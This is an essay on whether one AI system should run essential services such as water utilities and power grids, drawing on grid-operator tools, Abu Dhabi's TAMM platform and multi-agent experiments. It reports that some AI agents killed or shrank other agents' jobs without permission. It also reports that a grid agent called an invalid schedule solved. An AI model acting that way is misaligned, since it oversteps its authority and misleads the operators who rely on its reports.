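# Putting one AI system in charge of essential services: resilience and legitimacy

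## What would it mean for one AI to run an essential service?

An essential service is one whose interruption quickly harms health, safety or the economy. Power, water, transport, payments and welfare all qualify. European Union law uses a similar idea. A 2022 directive lists eleven critical sectors, including energy, drinking water and public administration, according to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026).

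Organisations that run essential services already use AI for many separate jobs, such as forecasting demand or checking applications. Under single-AI administration, one AI system would monitor the whole service, decide what to do, act on its decisions and handle exceptions. Supporters hope for better coordination and more consistent decisions. The worry is that the service would then depend on one system and its supplier. The nearest real cases, in electricity control rooms and in the government of Abu Dhabi, cover only parts of this work.

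### A water utility from end to end

Running a water utility end to end covers everything from reading sensors to turning valves. Sensors in the network measure pressure, flow, reservoir levels, and the amount of chlorine and dirt in the water. They send their readings to the utility's operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The utility uses those readings, the weather and the calendar to forecast how much water each district will use tomorrow. It then decides which pumps to run and when (electricity is often cheaper at night), how much chlorine to add, and how full to keep the reservoirs in case of a large fire. It carries out these decisions by sending new settings to the controllers, which start the pumps and turn the valves.

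Utilities automated much of this long ago, usually with a separate program for each job and control room staff to coordinate them. People still do most of the work when something unusual happens. Suppose the pressure in one district drops while the flow into it rises. A burst main or an open fire hydrant would produce that pattern, and a faulty sensor could produce half of it. The written procedure may not cover the case. Shutting the valve would keep the reservoir from draining but cut off two thousand homes and perhaps a dialysis clinic. Waiting for a crew to check would lose water and might let dirt into the pipes.

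In the morning, customers complain about brown water, a flooded cellar, and a bill that tripled because of a leak under the drive. Someone has to decide who gets a refund and on what evidence.

An AI administers a water utility if it schedules the pumps, decides whether to shut a valve, and then rules on the claim when a cellar floods. Scheduling the pumps is not enough by itself.

### Four meanings of "single"

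People use "single" for four different things here and often slide from one to another.

Having one AI run an essential service can mean that one running instance of the software sends every command, using a single view of the network's state. If that instance stops, no commands are sent.

It can also mean one model running in many instances. A utility could give each of its forty treatment works its own copy of the same AI, on a separate computer with no link to the others. A power cut at one site would then leave the other thirty-nine running. But a mistake from training is in all forty copies, so it can cause a common-mode failure, where several parts fail together because they share a cause.

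It can also mean one supplier. The forty works might use different models for dosing, pumping and leak detection, all from the same company. They would still be locked in, because leaving that supplier would be too expensive.

Finally, "single" can mean that one authority has the final say when others disagree, regardless of what software is used or who sells it. That authority need not be the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a range of arrangements in which the system acts without routine human involvement, acts under a supervisor who can interrupt it, waits for a person's approval before proceeding, or works within goals and limits that people set. They would let the system act alone on tasks too fast for people, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, but they want human approval before high-consequence steps such as restoring or reconfiguring a service. The valve at three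 in the morning looks like a case for approval. As they read it, the EU's AI Act does not forbid fully automated operation of infrastructure, though it does require that people be able to oversee it.

A service can depend on a single AI in some respects but not in others. Suppose one AI instance plans everything at a utility, but an engineer must approve each valve closure. The utility relies on one instance, one model and one supplier, but every serious decision involves two parties. A second utility uses a dozen agents built on models from three companies, but one of them, the coordinator, acts for all parts of the service and can overrule any of the others. If the coordinator decides badly, nobody is in a position to refuse, so the number of systems is a poor guide to which utility is safer.

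### Resilience and legitimacy

A reliable service rarely fails, while a resilient one can absorb a shock, keep a minimum service going and recover. Two water utilities could each lose 240 hours of supply over twenty years, one through an hour-long outage every month and the other through a single ten-day outage. The second is far more reliable by number of failures, with one against 240, but a household that can cope with an hour without water cannot cope with ten days. Sharma and Pursiainen trace a shift in infrastructure policy from preventing risks towards absorbing shocks and recovering from them. The distinction matters for a single AI because the record most likely to get it chosen, years of operation without a fault, is evidence only of reliability.

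Legitimacy can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that right comes from consent, elections, fair procedure or something else. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decider has that right, which surveys can measure. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 86% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted their government to do the right thing, against 53% across 28 other countries. The figure helps predict how readily residents would accept an AI that acts for the government, but it doesn't establish whether the AI, or the government, has the right to decide.

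### Electricity control rooms

Power grids have long been heavily automated. Protective devices disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and optimisation programs calculate which power stations should run. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that remains for people. Licensed dispatchers choose which problem the optimiser should solve, work out what to do when no solution stays within every limit, turn a solution into switching orders in a safe sequence, and negotiate with the many parties that can adjust their supply or demand. According to the paper, automation has never taken over this work, and the few AI agents that attempt it do so on a simulator.

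One of those prototypes is GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, for example to remove a line from the network and find the cheapest schedule without it. Agents built on large language models plan the steps, conventional solvers do the calculations, and the software checks the results before an agent explains them. One agent looks for the cheapest generator settings that keep the network within its limits. Another calculates what would overload if each line were removed in turn.

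In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested the system with six language models on standard test grids. On a grid with 118 nodes, all six succeeded at the scheduling task, but they agreed less well on which line failures would be most dangerous. Five models named the same five lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported 165%, and the researchers had no reference answer to check either list against. In the paper's printed example for the same grid, the agent reports the schedule as solved, then notes that generation falls 373.6 megawatts short of the load, a gap of nearly 9% that a valid solution cannot have. It advises the user to check how the program scaled the load. The agent was right to flag the problem, but the warning helps only if someone reads it. Today's models are much stronger and would presumably make mistakes less often.

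GridMind advises operators. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* page calls it a co-pilot, and Kim, one of its developers, says there that it does not replace operators.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built a tool closer to live operations called aLLarMa, described in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). An operator facing many alarms can ask it in plain English which of them concern voltage, or which keep switching on and off. It returns tables, diagrams and an explanation. The design keeps grid data separate from the language model, which EPRI says eliminates invented answers. A 2026 update added "basic suggested actions", but the operator still does the switching.

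The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) already uses AI agents every day. CAISO oversees reliability for much of the western United States, and power companies there must ask before they take a generator or line out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports figures from a 2026 conference panel: more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 40 hours of analysts' time to review each day's outages. One agent now reviews the next day's requests every night and flags anomalies. Others answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, or monitor critical outages and raise alerts. The agents analyse, monitor and advise, and human reviewers keep the final authority, even though some of the agents are labelled "autonomous".

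Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that sells the system, says the nightly analysis of more than 500 requests takes under eight minutes. The article gives no figure for how many problems the agents miss. Asked how to test for missed events, the panellists recommended comparing results with older methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence.

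CAISO has handed its AI agents mostly the gathering and checking in the dispatcher's loop. If OATI's figures are even roughly right, that part is worth having by itself, and an operator can stop there. That would weaken Zhang and colleagues' argument that the loop is indivisible, which would otherwise push grid operators towards single-AI administration. They hold that an agent that gathers evidence but does not frame the problem is an expensive dashboard, so an operator must hand over the whole loop or get little from it. They also propose a ladder of autonomy that runs from read-only access, through advice, to supervised control of the full loop. GridMind, aLLarMa and CAISO's agents all seem to belong on its two lowest rungs.

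The rest of the industry is probably no further along. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, did not hold its first annual summit on applying AI to its own work until October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

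### Abu Dhabi

In Abu Dhabi, AI already carries out administrative tasks, though it does not operate pumps or power lines. TAMM, Arabic for "consider it done", is an app that combines the services of more than 40 government bodies. The Department of Government Enablement (2026), which leads the programme, counted more than 1,150 services and 3.8 million users in January. *AI-native state* (Pereira, 2026) reports that by December an official of the same department cited roughly 1,200 services and about 5 million people.

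AutoGov, which the government added to the app in October 2025, is the part that acts. It renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. A resident enters preferences and gives consent once. Wesam Lootah, a director general in the department, told Yovchev (2026, *TAMM & AI in Government*) that when a renewal falls due, AutoGov detects the date, checks that the person is still eligible and coordinates the government bodies involved. An official told Rashid that using AutoGov is optional. AutoGov therefore handles sensing, deciding and acting in cases where little has changed since last time.

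The government's plans are much larger. It has committed AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) to a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, with more than 200 AI systems, and wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Official descriptions of what that would involve differ. The UAE government says the aim is to automate 100% of government processes. The Department of Government Enablement promises to digitise 100% of them, and a fully digital process can still leave the final decision to an official.

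The published numbers make progress hard to judge. Before the October 2025 launch, the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) announced over 100 AI uses in more than 40 government bodies. Lootah gave the same two figures a year later, with another 200 uses in development, and so did the official Pereira quotes in December 2026. The actual number of uses may have grown, since 100 is a minimum, but the published count has not changed in over a year.

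The performance figures need similar care. Lootah says that TAMM handles more than 17 million transactions a year and that 96% of them finish autonomously. In January his department said that TAMM "resolves" 95% of requests through AI. Both percentages are the government's own, and neither comes with a definition. The 96% may include transactions that need neither an official nor AI, such as paying a parking fine online.

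Harder cases still go to people. A resident can photograph a broken streetlight, and the app will send the report to the right department, which cannot close it until the resident confirms the repair (The Next Web, *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI*). For permits and certificates, the government and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have turned a set of regulations into a form that AI can read. The system checks an application and links each finding to the rule behind it. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot is running on food imports and that officials make the final decisions. It is less clear who decides elsewhere. The Media Office's list of TAMM's functions includes "predictive decision processing for routine approvals" but does not specify whether an official looks at each one.

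### How single are these systems?

| System | Running instances | Models | Suppliers | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Several agents in one shared session | Interchangeable; six tested | Argonne, plus the maker of the language model | The engineer |
| aLLarMa | A separate copy wherever a utility installs it | The utility's choice | EPRI, plus the maker of the language model | The operator |
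| CAISO's outage agents | Several agents under one shared coordinator | Not stated | OATI | Human reviewers |
| TAMM and AutoGov | One app, over 100 AI uses behind it | Several | Microsoft, G42 companies, OpenAI and others | Officials for permits; AutoGov for renewals that residents have authorised |

None of the four arrangements is single in every sense. CAISO's comes closest to having a single supplier, because OATI built the agents and also provides the outage management system they work in.

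Abu Dhabi is harder to classify because its many AI applications run on what is nearly a single underlying system, and the same companies recur among its suppliers. Microsoft and Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, are building one cloud system for the whole government. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) has also made Microsoft's Copilot the standard AI tool for office work. Another G42 subsidiary, Inception42, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. At the December event that Pereira covers, a regional president of Nokia advised governments against relying on one provider.

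Several governments may also come to depend on the same platform without any one of them noticing from the inside. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi launched a private company to offer its government AI platform to governments worldwide, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026). Two countries that bought it would have separate authorities, and probably separate instances, but would run the same software.

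Abu Dhabi does have something like a single authority with the final say, and it is human. The Next Web argues that the project works only because an absolute monarchy can order every department to take part. AutoGov has authority only over renewals and payments that a resident has agreed to in advance. Its remit is modest compared with that of the AI system to which Albania has given the title of minister. To administer a service in the full sense, AutoGov would also have to decide disputed cases, such as an applicant whose circumstances have changed or a late payer with a good excuse, and its decisions would have to be final.

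## What is gained by putting one system in charge?

The first argument for a single system is that it can coordinate decisions. People who each make a sensible choice can end up with a result that none of them would have picked, and a planner who sees the whole situation can avoid that. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple example in 1920.

### Two roads and a toll

Suppose a crowd of drivers wants to get from a suburb to a railway station. The wide road takes an hour however many people use it. The narrow road is shorter but slows down with traffic. Its travel time in hours equals the share of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and a full hour if all of them do. A driver choosing alone should take the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. Since all the drivers reason this way, they all take the narrow road and spend an hour travelling.

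If a central controller assigns the routes and sends a share x of the drivers down the narrow road, those drivers spend x hours each and the others spend one hour, so the average is x² + (1 − x) hours. The average is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x is one half. Half the drivers then arrive in 30 minutes and the rest still take an hour. The controller has saved a quarter of the total travel time without building anything, and nobody is worse off.

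The size of the gain depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If every road's travel time rises in a straight line, the average when drivers choose separately is at most 4/3 of the optimum, the ratio in Pigou's example. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces that result to earlier work and adds that steeper curves have no such limit. For example, if the narrow road's travel time were the fourth power of its share of traffic, the best plan would send about 67% of drivers there and cut the average travel time from 1 to about 0.47.

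However, a toll can achieve the same result as the controller without anyone telling drivers where to go. If the road authority charges drivers on the narrow road a toll worth half an hour of their time, taking that road is equivalent to a trip of x + 0.5 hours, while the wide road still takes 1 hour. Drivers then switch between the roads until x is one half. The average travel time is again 0.75 hours, and the authority can hand the toll money back.

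An authority that sets tolls by the textbook method charges drivers for the delay they impose on others, so it has to know how much traffic to expect. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. An authority that expected only a quarter of the full traffic on Pigou's narrow road would set a toll of 0.25. If all the traffic then arrived, three quarters of it would take the narrow road and the average cost would be 0.81. In another of the paper's networks, the average cost is 1 with no toll and 1.25 with a toll set for twice the actual traffic. A toll of 0.5 on Pigou's narrow road works at every level of traffic. The paper proves that tolls like this exist on any network whose congestion curves share a certain form, although some of the tolls may have to be negative.

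AI agents run into Pigou's problem too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. One server could take six jobs per round and the other could take two. When agents running one OpenAI model could all see the previous round's traffic, all 16 went to the larger server. The ten left over then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. Seeing the traffic made the crowding worse because every agent drew the same conclusion from it. In a later test, the researchers gave each agent a number with no instructions on how to use it. With two of the models, agents that had different numbers spread themselves across the servers and finished more jobs.

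### Power plants under one operator

Electricity grids provide evidence at full scale. In 1999 the United States had 98 control areas, most of which chose which of their own power plants to run and traded with their neighbours contract by contract. By 2012, 60 of them had handed that choice to a regional operator, which collects bids from generators and runs the cheapest plants the transmission lines can accommodate. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) compares areas that switched with areas that did not, hour by hour, and finds that switching cut production costs by 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity and gained 55% more from trade, and the cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%.

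Cicala's 2017 draft of the same paper explains why contracts between pairs of utilities miss some of these gains. A transmission line's limit applies to the net flow, so power sold from east to west offsets power sold from west to east. A sale that would overload the line by itself becomes possible if someone pairs it with a sale in the other direction. Two utilities negotiating a contract cannot see every other deal that might free up the line, but the regional operator can.

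Electricity markets are probably the best real evidence for central coordination of an essential service, although the central operator's role is limited. It runs an auction in which separately owned generators bid what they are willing to produce and at what price. The Western Energy Imbalance Market, which CAISO runs, is even less centralised, because utilities keep control of their own areas and use the market to trade in real time. CAISO puts the savings since 2014 at $9.08 billion in *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts with first Extended Day-Ahead Market* (2026). That is the operator's own estimate, but even a fraction of it would be a large gain from coordination among organisations that remain separate.

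### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested the same choice with AI agents. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings where several people want more of a shared resource than there is. They compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In the second, each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The third was the same as the second but without messages. They used up to five models per setting and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In all four settings, the coordinator did better than the separate agents that could message each other.

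In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an AI usage budget that is too small to run all their overnight jobs. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could talk scored 30%, and silent teams scored 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Large teams did badly partly because most of their members did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models instead interfered with each other, killing or shrinking another agent's job without permission four to seven times per run on average. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, presumably because some jobs had to be cut and no agent had the authority to cut them.

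The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the score, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But the comparison favored the leads, because the researchers told them to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to split it evenly, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done better too.

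In the merge queue, four programmers each want a fix included in a software release, but the test machines cannot test all four before the deadline. Coordinators delivered 92% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5, compared with 81% and 78% for teams. Coordinators nearly always merged the more valuable fixes first, while teams put fewer than half of the pairs of fixes in the right order.

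The teams here lacked a ranking of priorities. When the researchers gave every agent the release manager's ranking and had a lead drop the least important fix at the start, teams reached 97% with both models, though on only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the ranking and no lead. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without a ranking lowered the Opus 5 teams' result from 65% to 38%.

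The third setting is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, and for each one somebody has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient in time and find the displaced patient a new slot. In the team version, each caller has a separate agent, so each scenario has 17 to 52 agents. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, coordinators beat teams for all five models. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6-sol, with 93% for the coordinator and 57% for the team. When a single call contained all the facts, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the models.

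Having all the information in one place explains only part of how a coordinator helps. For 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in the several-call scenarios, the agent responsible had every relevant fact and still did not book the patient in time. Many of the failures came from the agent booking a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

Better instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told every agent in the teams to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The rate for Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for their coordinator. As with the shared budget, the coordinator did not get the improved instructions, but the result suggests that much of the original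 gap came from the lack of a policy that any real clinic would have written down.

In the last setting, a group orders a meal or books a trip together, and one member has a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. Timing was a likely cause of the teams' failures. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Putting a lead in charge of checkout barely helped. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun, 47% succeeded with a lead, compared with 46% with no changes and 73% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

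### Responsibility for the whole

A single agent also has nobody else to leave a problem to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine running the same model. It made this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these patient records, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts and assigned each to a coder, and the coders could not message one another.

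With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of agents than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, less likely to notice that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested, noticed and tried a fix. Naming one coder as safety lead and writing down the safety requirements usually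 helped, but group chats and mutual review did not reliably do so.

The sepsis result doesn't generalise neatly to other tasks. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The others lost between 12 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the loss only for Opus 4.7. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, produced a clear gap for Opus 4.1 and smaller ones for most other models. Calling the teams' sepsis programs worse is also a value judgement. They missed more patients but cost less, and the researchers treat the single agent's choice as the correct one. Most people would agree with them about sepsis, but might not agree about how much a water utility should spend to prevent a rare outage.

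Every agent on a team ran the same model, so this is evidence for giving one agent responsibility for the whole job, not for buying everything from one supplier. A utility could make one agent, or one engineer, responsible for the entire network while using models from several companies.

### Consistency, scale, speed and accountability

One system with one set of instructions should treat like cases more alike than many local offices would. Two households with the same flooded cellar should get the same refund, but forty offices will probably interpret a refund policy in slightly different ways. An auditor would also have only one system to examine, which some people think makes bias easier to find. Consistency does not require a single system, since separate agents in the merge queue followed the same order once they had the same ranking. But a fair policy on flooded cellars is much harder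 to write down than a ranking of four software fixes.

Scale is a stronger argument for putting one system in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that a centre needs only one link to each site, while n sites dealing directly with each other need n(n − 1). For a utility with forty treatment works, that is 40 links instead of 1,560, counting each direction separately. Machine-readable knowledge also costs almost nothing to copy, so a lesson learned at one site could reach the other thirty-nine overnight. Firms were already exploiting this in the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

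In the model, central ownership of two sites is more productive whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which a local manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both sites together, and α is the share of that effort's value the manager could get without headquarters. If managers could get 20% of the value alone, central ownership is sure to be more productive when direction from headquarters raises the value of their effort by more than 60%.

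Headquarters may also be able to keep track of only K of the N sites, in which case the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With forty sites and the same α of 20%, λ must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can follow ten sites, but only 1.2 if it can follow all forty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict more centralisation because they expect AI to increase K enormously. The formula covers who owns what and how hard people then work, but not what happens to the forty sites when headquarters stops working.

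Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could instead favour decentralization. It could give local managers expertise that headquarters has and they lack, in areas like marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand as well as a chain does. By the same reasoning, a small-town water utility might get first-rate pump scheduling without joining anything larger. Goldfarb's argument depends on AI being widely available from competing suppliers, which is a reasonable assumption for general-purpose models but less clearly so for specialised control systems.

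Speed is a better reason to automate than to centralise. For jobs that take milliseconds, such as balancing electrical load, a controller next to the equipment often works better than a distant one, since signals take time to travel and links fail, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge. A single system saves time mainly on slower decisions, where separate operators would otherwise have to negotiate. During a drought, it could reduce pumping in six districts at once, without waiting for their managers to confer.

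Putting one system in charge also makes accountability clearer than it usually is with many contractors. When one system runs everything, the billing contractor cannot blame the company that sold the leak detector, and a customer with a flooded cellar knows where to complain. But nobody can fine or dismiss software, so some person or organisation has to answer for it, and a utility that uses a dozen systems can appoint such a person too.

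### Local knowledge

The classic objection to central control comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer will sail half empty this week. Reports to a central office lose this detail because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what is happening elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Pigou's toll works in much the same way.

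Workers in essential services may have similar local knowledge. A technician may know that one pressure sensor sticks after heavy rain. A benefits clerk may know that a local employer always pays its December wages late, so a sudden drop in a worker's income that month doesn't mean the worker is earning less.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI has considerably weakened Hayek's objection. Sensors, transcripts and sales records now capture much of what used to stay in people's heads, and staff at Walmart's headquarters may know a shop's customers better than its manager does. They accept that machines still struggle with rare situations that have left little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, but they expect these exceptions to shrink over time. That may be good enough for most businesses, but a utility's emergencies tend to be rare and turbulent, and the quality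 of its decisions matters most during them.

Hayek's objection to central planning was about whole economies. He also considers a single mind with all the data for "some small, self-contained economic system", and observes that it would need something like internal prices for its calculations. A water network is far smaller than an economy, instruments can measure most of its physical state, and a control room already directs it from the centre, so the objection has little force against central pump scheduling. It has more force when a main may have burst and only the crew can see the street, and still more when a decision depends on the details of somebody's life, as in many benefits claims.

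The experiments with AI agents cannot settle this question, because they give the coordinator knowledge that Hayek said no central authority could have. In the clinic experiment, every relevant fact about a patient eventually reached the coordinator in writing, and collecting it took no effort. Nobody tested what happens when a receptionist notices an important fact but never types it. Regional grid operators deal with the problem by asking generator owners for bids, which lets them coordinate without learning everything the owners know.

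### From simulated offices to real networks

These simulations have other limits as a guide to infrastructure. The largest team in either study had 52 agents, and the clinic scenarios lasted a single morning. The researchers also knew what each outcome was worth, so they could calculate the best possible result and score everyone against it. People who depend on a public service disagree about what it should achieve, and that disagreement is much of what makes the service hard to run.

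The teams were also a weak comparison because they had no history together and, at first, no leader or agreed priorities. Real utilities have had decades to develop all of these. Cicala's 5% is probably a better guide to the size of the gain than the doubling of scores on the shared budget, because the regional grid operators took over from organisations that already coordinated their own areas competently. The savings are still large, at about $3 billion a year according to Cicala's earlier draft.

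None of the experiments tested what happens when the coordinator breaks down. In the shared-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues excluded any run in which an agent's calls to its AI provider failed four times in a row, usually because the provider was overloaded or limiting use. That is sensible for measuring coordination, but a water utility would have to keep supplying water during the same failure.

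## Why can one shared system fail everywhere at once?

If ten utilities each run their own system, they will mostly fail on different days, and those still working can lend crews and equipment to the one that isn't. If all ten rely on the same system, they can all lose service at once, leaving none able to help the others.

One way a shared system can fail everywhere at once is through a common-mode failure, in which separate parts fail from the same cause even if they are not connected. Suppose forty water treatment works run the same dosing software, and the software cannot handle 29 February. When that date begins, all forty stop adding chlorine, including any that the utility has disconnected from its network.

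In a cascade, one part fails and others follow because they depend on it or have to take over its work. Suppose five pumps share a load of 100 units and each can move at most 24. If one pump breaks, the other four have to move 25 each, so they overload and shut down too. If the total load were 95, the four would have to move only 23.75 each and would keep running.

Disconnecting the treatment works from each other could stop pump overloads from cascading between sites, but it would not help with a software fault that hits every site on 29 February. Buying different software for each site would help with that fault, but the pumps would still overload.

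### Ten regions

Suppose a country has ten regions, and the system that runs each region's water supply fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, at least one region is down on 9.6% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰). All ten are down together on average once every 10²⁰ days, which is about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Suppose instead that the regions share one system that also fails on 1% of days. All ten then go down on the same days. The average is still 0.1 regional outages a day, but the country has an outage somewhere on about 4 days a year instead of 35, so the shared system looks better to a minister who counts bad days.

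The case for separate systems depends on harm growing faster than the number of regions affected. It probably does, because a region without water needs its neighbours' tankers, spare parts and hospital beds. A simple assumption is that each affected region suffers in proportion to how many regions are down. Total harm is then the square of that number, so one region down counts as 1 and all ten count as 100. With independent systems, the expected harm per day is the variance of the number of regions down plus the square of its mean, which is 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109. With the shared system, it is 0.01 × 100 = 1. To match the independent systems, the shared system would have to fail about nine times less often, or roughly one day every two and a half years.

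That requirement is demanding but plausible. A country that buys one system can spend far more on testing it than any region could alone, and an engineer who finds a fault in one region can fix it in all ten. The square is also an assumption. If the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2, the shared system needs to be only about three times as reliable as separate ones, and if harm simply adds up across regions, it needs to be only as reliable as they are.

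Most real arrangements fall between full independence and complete sharing. Engineers measure where they fall with the shared-cause fraction, or beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that hit all its copies at once. Karl Fleming introduced it in 1975 for nuclear safety studies. In the table, each region fails on about 1% of days, and only this fraction changes.

| Shared-cause fraction | Days with some region down | All ten down together | Expected harm per day |
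|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | One day in 10²⁰ | 0.109 |
| 1% | 9.5% | One day in 10,000, or every 27 years | 0.118 |
| 10% | 8.7% | One day in 1,000, or every 2.7 years | 0.197 |
| 100% | 1% | One day in 100 | 1 |

If a shared cause is behind just 1% of failures, a nationwide outage goes from never happening to happening about once a generation. The shared cause would also be very hard to detect beforehand, because each region would have three or four ordinary outages a year, and a decade of records would probably look the same as if the failures were independent.

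### How failures spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for operators to stop and think. Small faults can then combine before anyone understands them. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

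Perrow also saw a contradiction in how to manage such systems. Complexity favours decentralised control, because people close to the equipment need freedom to investigate odd readings, but tight coupling leaves time only for a rehearsed response, which favours central control. Supporters of single-AI administration could reply that an AI might do both, since it can examine thousands of readings and still respond quickly. That seems plausible for problems that resemble its training or simulations. But putting more jobs under one system also creates new interactions. If one AI handles both billing and pressure for a utility, a mistake in customer records could lead it to close a valve, which could not happen when separate programs did those jobs.

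Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few accidents. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so a long safe record cannot easily refute it. The theory is more useful for identifying where trouble might start than for forecasting accidents.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents a mathematical model of cascading failures, using Italy's blackout of September 2003 as its example. By the paper's account, power stations shut down, parts of the communications network that controlled the grid failed as a result, and more power stations then shut down. In the model, every node in one network depends on a partner in another. A node works only if its partner works and it is still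 connected to the main body of its own network.

Suppose an accident leaves a fraction p of a network's nodes intact, and each node has k links on average, placed at random. If the network stands alone, the share S of nodes that still work satisfies S = p(1 − e^(−kS)), because a working node must have survived the accident and have at least one link to the working part. If the network depends on a second one, each node's partner there also needs such a link, so the factor in parentheses is squared, giving S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

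A network that depends on another can fail completely after damage it would survive alone. With four links per node, an accident that destroys 39% of an independent network leaves about 54% of it working. When two networks depend on each other, destroying 38% of one leaves about 37% working, but destroying 39% leaves nothing working. Operators could therefore see such a system survive one accident and then lose all of it to a slightly larger one.

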